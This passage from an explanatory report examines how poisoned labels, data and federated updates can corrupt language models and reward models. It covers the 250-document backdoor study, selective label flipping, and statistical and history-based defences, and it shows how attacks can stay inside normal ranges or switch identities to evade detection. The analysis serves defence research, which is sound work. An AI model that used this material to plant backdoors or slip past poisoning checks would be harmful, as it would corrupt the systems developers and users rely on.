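Fleisig and colleagues attribute this to how spammers behave. Most spammers' answers looked much like everyone else's. The recognisable minority tended to repeat the same answer, so their answers were less random than honest people's. In simulations, all three methods worked well against random answers, but the two based on agreement failed against spammers who always gave the most common answer. They caution that earlier researchers identified the "known" spammers and may have made mistakes. They recommend adding other evidence, such as control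 questions and the time spent on each task.

### Spam and sabotage in commercial labelling

Companies that sell labelling have dealt with large-scale spam. In *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore describes internal documents that the magazine *Inc.* obtained from Scale AI, which supplied training data to Google. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors to a project meant for experts submitted gibberish, false information and text written by ChatGPT. A former manager said the company once assigned 800 spammers to their team.

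According to the documents, Scale AI excluded contributors from certain countries and advised supervisors to use a tool that purportedly detects AI-written text. Some people the company caught returned by disguising their location. A spokesperson said that *Inc.*'s story contained many inaccuracies and that the company had clear safeguards to remove spam before delivering data to customers.

A company can also expel innocent workers. Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, reports that files Scale AI left open to the public labelled some workers as cheating and named others it had banned by mistake.

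OpenAI's contractors have faced similar checks more recently. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that several had lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. Human reviewers look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and unusually fast work. They are instructed to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. They may not use AI detectors, which are considered unreliable, or tell contractors what aroused suspicion. These methods suit written work, which gives a reviewer far more to examine than a choice between two answers.

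Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating answers. Those other ratings could expose the sabotage if they covered the same pairs. At the 16 experts' agreement rates, somebody who always picked the worse answer would have a 97% chance of failing a three-sigma test after ten pairs. Somebody who chose at random would have a similar chance of failing after about 50 pairs.

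## Whether poisoned contributions have to stand out

A three-sigma test depends on poisoned contributions standing out, and they don't have to. A contractor who always picks the worse answer is easy to catch because the sabotage affects every label. But small coordinated changes to model updates can ruin a model while every contributor stays within the normal range, and a few hundred bad examples can change a model's behaviour without noticeably moving any contributor's average. Tracking each contributor over many rounds can expose a steady bias in updates, at least when honest contributors have similar data. It helps much less against a few hundred bad examples, which developers have to look for in the data itself.

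### Harm within the normal range

Honest noise largely cancels out in an average, but changes in the same direction add up. Suppose 80 honest contributors and 20 colluders each send a value for one parameter. The honest values have a standard deviation of σ, and the colluders all send a value 1σ above the honest mean. The colluders move the average by 0.2σ, while honest noise typically moves it by only 0.09σ. None of the colluders' values looks suspicious, because about a third of honest Gaussian values are at least that far from the mean.

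Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that a fifth of the workers could cut an image model's accuracy by 50% while staying about one standard deviation from the honest mean. The attack worked against the robust aggregation rules then in use, including Krum and the trimmed mean, which examined each round on its own. Later defences differ mainly in that they also use what each contributor sent in earlier rounds.

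### Half a percent of the labels

A very small number of poisoned preference labels can do serious harm. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained two small reward models on about 102,000 preference pairs about safety, then tested how well each model scored answers to safety questions and to ordinary chat. They repeated the training with some of the labels reversed, chosen either at random or to damage safety.

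| Labels reversed | Safety, 1B model | Safety, 3B model | Chat, 1B model | Chat, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 94.9 | 89.4 | 89.1 |
| 0.5%, random | 93.2 | 94.7 | 91.9 | 90.2 |
| 0.5%, selected | 83.1 | 86.9 | 89.1 | 90.8 |
| 5%, random | 92.8 | 93.9 | 84.1 | 84.6 |
| 5%, selected | 71.8 | 75.1 | 91.3 | 90.5 |

The harm from false labels depends much more on which labels are false than on how many. Reversing about 510 selected labels lowered the safety scores by eight or nine points and left the chat scores almost unchanged. Reversing ten times as many at random hardly affected safety. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) also found reward models resistant to random errors. Between 16% and 33% of labels had to be wrong, depending on the model, to halve the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers.

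*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that an attacker who can only add new preference data may need a large amount of it to mislead the model. It also cites later research in which a small subset of false labels was enough.

Measuring each labeller's agreement with others would reveal little unless a few people supplied most of the false labels. In a preference dataset examined in *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025), people answered about 180 questions each. At that rate, labelling 102,000 pairs once would take about 570 people. If three of them supplied all 510 false labels, they would disagree with their peers on most pairs, and a three-sigma test would catch them easily.

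If 57 of the labellers each supplied nine false labels, their expected agreement with two agreeing peers would fall only from 81% to 77.9%, using the rates for the 16 experts in the previous section. Over 180 pairs, an honest labeller's agreement rate has a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so the false labels would lower the rate by about one standard deviation. To have an even chance of catching these 57 labellers, the test would need about 1,440 pairs from each. Even then, differences between honest labellers could hide them.

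Measuring agreement also requires several labels per pair, and a majority vote among those labels would overrule many of the isolated false ones anyway. The attack is most dangerous when a developer collects only one label per pair.

Tests on the preference pairs themselves can also miss poison. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) tried six statistical detectors on poisoned preference pairs for image generation. The detectors caught under 7% of the poisoned pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate and at most 23.8% at a 5% rate. Rules based on standard deviations caught no more than 8.6%.

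### About 250 documents

The best-known study of small amounts of poison is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, intended to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

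The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work reliably at any size with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, so an attacker would not need to control any fixed share of the data, at least for this behaviour and these sizes.

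Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They note that an attacker could infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply developers with fine-tuning data, but that there is less research on how practical this would be.

Producing gibberish is fairly harmless, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours. Later training can also weaken the poison, and further training on clean text gradually reduced the success of another backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), poison making up 0.001% of the training text measurably shifted a small model's answers, but after fine-tuning the smallest model kept about 40% of the poisoning's effect and the largest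 ones less than 15%.

The number of poisoned documents needed may not be constant for other kinds of harm either. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how much poison worsens a model's predictions of ordinary text and reports that the effect depends on the model's size and how far training has progressed.

A three-sigma test would miss 250 poisoned documents. Suppose, for example, that 100 contributors share the largest model's training text equally over 1,000 rounds. Each contributor would process about 1,550 documents per round and 1.55 million in total.

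1. A contributor's update averages the effects of its documents. If ordinary documents' effects on a parameter have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 1,550 has a standard deviation of 1/√1,550, or 0.025.
2. Suppose a poisoned document has an effect of 10, which is extreme for a single document. It moves the average by 10/1,550, or 0.0065.
3. The contributor's update therefore shifts by only about a quarter of its own standard deviation.
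4. If one contributor had all 250 documents, its total over the whole run would shift by 250 × 10/√1,550,000, or two standard deviations.

Even in a perfect record of that contributor's updates, the deviation would typically be less than three sigma. A document affects a real neural network in more complicated ways than this, but the arithmetic shows why a handful of examples is hard to detect from averages.

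The poison might not come from a contributor. An attacker could, for example, have placed documents on web pages that ended up in the text that Covenant-72B's organisers hand out. Every contributor would then be honest, so testing contributors would not reveal the source of the poison.

### How records expose a steady bias

A steady bias in updates is easier to detect, because the attacker has to repeat it. Suppose a contributor's value for some parameter has a bias of 0.5σ in every round, where σ is the standard deviation of its noise, and the noise is independent from round to round. After T rounds, the biases add up to 0.5Tσ, but the noise partly cancels out, so its total has a standard deviation of only √T × σ.

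| Rounds | Total bias | Standard deviation of total noise | Bias in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5σ | 1σ | 0.5 |
| 9 | 4.5σ | 3σ | 1.5 |
| 36 | 18σ | 6σ | 3 |
| 100 | 50σ | 10σ | 5 |

The bias reaches three sigma after 36 rounds, when the test has an even chance of catching the contributor because noise is as likely to pull the total below the cut-off as to push it further above. *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (Behfar and Mortier, 2026) gives the number of rounds needed for reliable detection as ((z₁ + z₂)σ/b)², where b is the bias, z₁ is the cut-off (3 here) and z₂ depends on the chance of detection required. A 95% chance needs z₂ = 1.645, so a half-sigma bias takes (4.645/0.5)², or about 87 rounds.

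Smaller biases take much longer to detect. A bias of 0.1σ needs 900 rounds to reach three sigma. But a record limits the harm a contributor can do without being caught. To keep its total below three sigma over T rounds, a contributor must keep its average bias below 3/√T σ. The limit is 0.5σ over 36 rounds, 0.3σ over 100 and 0.03σ over 10,000.

### Defences that use the past

Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, built a defence on this principle. Their "safeguard" applies something like Sen's majority test to each worker's running total:

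1. The server adds up the gradients that each worker has sent since the start of the current window. It keeps one total for a short window and another for a long one.
2. For each window, it finds a worker whose total lies within a set distance of more than half of all workers' totals, and uses that worker as the reference point.
3. It removes any worker whose total is more than twice that distance from the reference point in either window.
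4. It averages the latest gradients of the workers who remain.

They prove that, with suitable distances, the server is very unlikely to remove an honest worker, and that any poisoned worker who escapes removal has little influence on training. In their tests on CIFAR-10 photographs, four of the ten workers were poisoned. Against the kind of attack Baruch and colleagues had studied, the safeguard caught all four, and the model reached about 92% accuracy, the same as without an attack. Four rules without memory, including Krum and the median, reached between 21% and 33% accuracy.

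Allen-Zhu and colleagues also designed an attack to stay just inside the safeguard's limits. The safeguard caught nobody, but accuracy fell only to 89%. The attack did more damage on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs, where accuracy was 60%, compared with about 68% under most other attacks. The safeguard also caught nobody when poisoned workers used false labels, but the model lost no accuracy.

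The safeguard still depends on some trusted information. Allen-Zhu and colleagues had to run the task on a worker they knew to be honest before they could choose the distances. Their proof also assumes that honest gradients rarely stray far from their mean, which may not hold for language models.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, who also developed bucketing, reached a similar conclusion about memory with a different argument in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020). They proved that rules that ignore which contributor sent what in earlier rounds, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, always leave some error. More training cannot remove it, because the poisoned updates in each round can look like ordinary noise.

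Their remedy is for each contributor to send a running average of its gradients, known as momentum, instead of the latest gradient alone:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × latest gradient

With β = 0.9, the running average settles at about 23% of the noise in a single gradient, while a steady bias keeps its full size. A bias of half a standard deviation in a single gradient becomes 2.2 standard deviations in the average, or 7.1 with β = 0.99. The server applies a robust rule such as clipping to these averages. It can't verify that a poisoned contributor averaged its gradients, but a false value now has to fit into a much narrower range of honest values.

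Karimireddy and colleagues prove that clipping with momentum brings the remaining error towards zero as training continues. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 25 contributors, five of them poisoned in most of the attacks and 11 in one. It came very close to attack-free accuracy against the two attacks designed to hide in the noise. Unlike the safeguard, it doesn't permanently remove contributors, which Karimireddy and colleagues consider high-risk.

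Newer detectors combine the repaired three-sigma test with information from past updates. In *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) measure how far 22 features of each update are from the median, in scaled MADs. They use these measurements and past updates in three main tests, and normally treat an update as suspect if it fails at least two. They also keep a running average of small changes in the structure of each contributor's updates, so a persistent drift in one direction can trigger an alarm.

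Against Subramanian and colleagues' detector, six backdoor attacks worked 1.51% of the time on average, and the models' ordinary accuracy was 94.8%. The researchers also designed an attack to evade their detector. It worked 1.53% of the time against the detector but 99.5% of the time against AlignIns, which had done well in several earlier tests. These results come from the detector's designers, and other attackers may find weaknesses they didn't think of.

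### Honest contributors who drift

Keeping a running total of each contributor's deviations makes honest contributors with unusual data more likely to be flagged. If a hospital's patients shift its updates by half a standard deviation in every round, its total will also reach the three-sigma threshold after 36 rounds. For both defences that have proofs, the proofs exclude this case by assuming that honest contributors' gradients have the same mean.

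The test is weaker if honest contributors also have steady biases. If those biases have a standard deviation of 0.25σ, the standard deviation of honest totals after T rounds is √(T + (0.25T)²) × σ. The expected total for an attacker with a bias of 0.5σ is then 1.7 standard deviations from the honest mean after 36 rounds, and it never gets beyond two, because the honest biases accumulate as fast as the attacker's.

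Labellers raise the same difficulty. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that variation between labels is often structured, not just noise, and considers whether changes in a labeller's state while working could systematically distort the labels. Such distortions would build up in an honest labeller's record too.

The server could instead compare each contributor with its own past. *STAR-FL* (2026) predicts each contributor's next update from its earlier ones and groups contributors by how well the prediction fits. It treats the smaller group as malicious, so it still needs an honest majority. This method can catch an attacker who is active only in some rounds, and an honest hospital with unusual but stable data should pass. However, it could miss an attacker whose bias has been steady from the start, because that attacker is also consistent with its own past.

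### Contributors without a long record

Records are useful only if the server can recognise a contributor from one round to the next. An attacker who returns under a new name starts again with a total of zero. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that if the set of poisoned contributors can change every round, their lower limit on error applies to every method, including their own. They suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with identification. That would suit a group of hospitals, but not an open project such as Covenant-72B or Agora.

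Allen-Zhu and colleagues found that the safeguard could handle some changes of identity if it readmitted everyone at the end of each long window. Readmission also lets a worker return after a temporary fault. The approach works only if identities stay fixed within a window, so an attacker with an unlimited supply of new accounts could still avoid building up a record.

Even a contributor with a fixed identity may appear too rarely. Shrestha and Joshi's experiments selected 10 of 50 contributors per round, so 36 appearances would take an average of 180 rounds. In a project that selected 1% of its thousands of phones each round, 36 appearances would take an average of 3,600 rounds.

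Behfar and Mortier try to avoid this problem by training several models side by side, each on updates from a random subset of contributors. If one model drifts away from the others, the server looks among the contributors who trained it for those responsible. Behfar and Mortier report that this detects poisoning earlier and more reliably than testing individual histories. Their simulated contributors trained on a small hand-written pool of sentence openings, so the result is only weak evidence of how the method would handle the variety of real users' text.

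### Examining the data

A developer who can see the data doesn't have to rely on averages. Anthropic argues that this gives defenders some advantage, because an attacker must choose the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the dataset and the trained model. The advantage applies to preference labels but not to federated learning, where the examples stay on contributors' devices.

Shi and colleagues used their method, SAFER, to clean preference data as well as to measure the harm that false labels can do. It looks at how a reward model represents the two answers in a pair:

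1. A sparse autoencoder, a second neural network, breaks the reward model's internal activity into 16,384 features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas.
2. SAFER finds the features whose activity differs most between preferred and rejected answers. An AI model, GPT-4o, rates how relevant each one is to safety, and the researchers keep the 32 that received the top rating.
3. Each pair receives a score for how much more strongly the preferred answer shows safe features, and how much less strongly it shows unsafe ones, than the rejected answer does. The calculation adjusts for the answers' lengths.
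4. The developer removes the pairs with the lowest scores and trains a new reward model on the rest.

Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 and the larger model's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing a random 4% gave 93.0 and 94.3. The improvement is modest, and removing up to 10% of the pairs brought no further gain. Shi and colleagues suggest that heavier filtering also discards rare borderline cases that the model needs to learn from.

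Reversing a label swaps the preferred and rejected answers, which changes the sign of the pair's score. A false label on a clear-cut safety question would therefore move the pair from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom, where a reviewer would look first. The shift doesn't depend on who supplied the label, how many other labels that person falsified or whether anybody else judged the same pair.

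But Shi and colleagues cleaned ordinary data and didn't test how many deliberately false labels the score would find. They also took the features from a reward model trained on the original labels, so the features might be less reliable if an attacker had already poisoned those labels. And SAFER looks only for the subject its users choose, so a search for unsafe answers would probably miss labels that favour one company's products.
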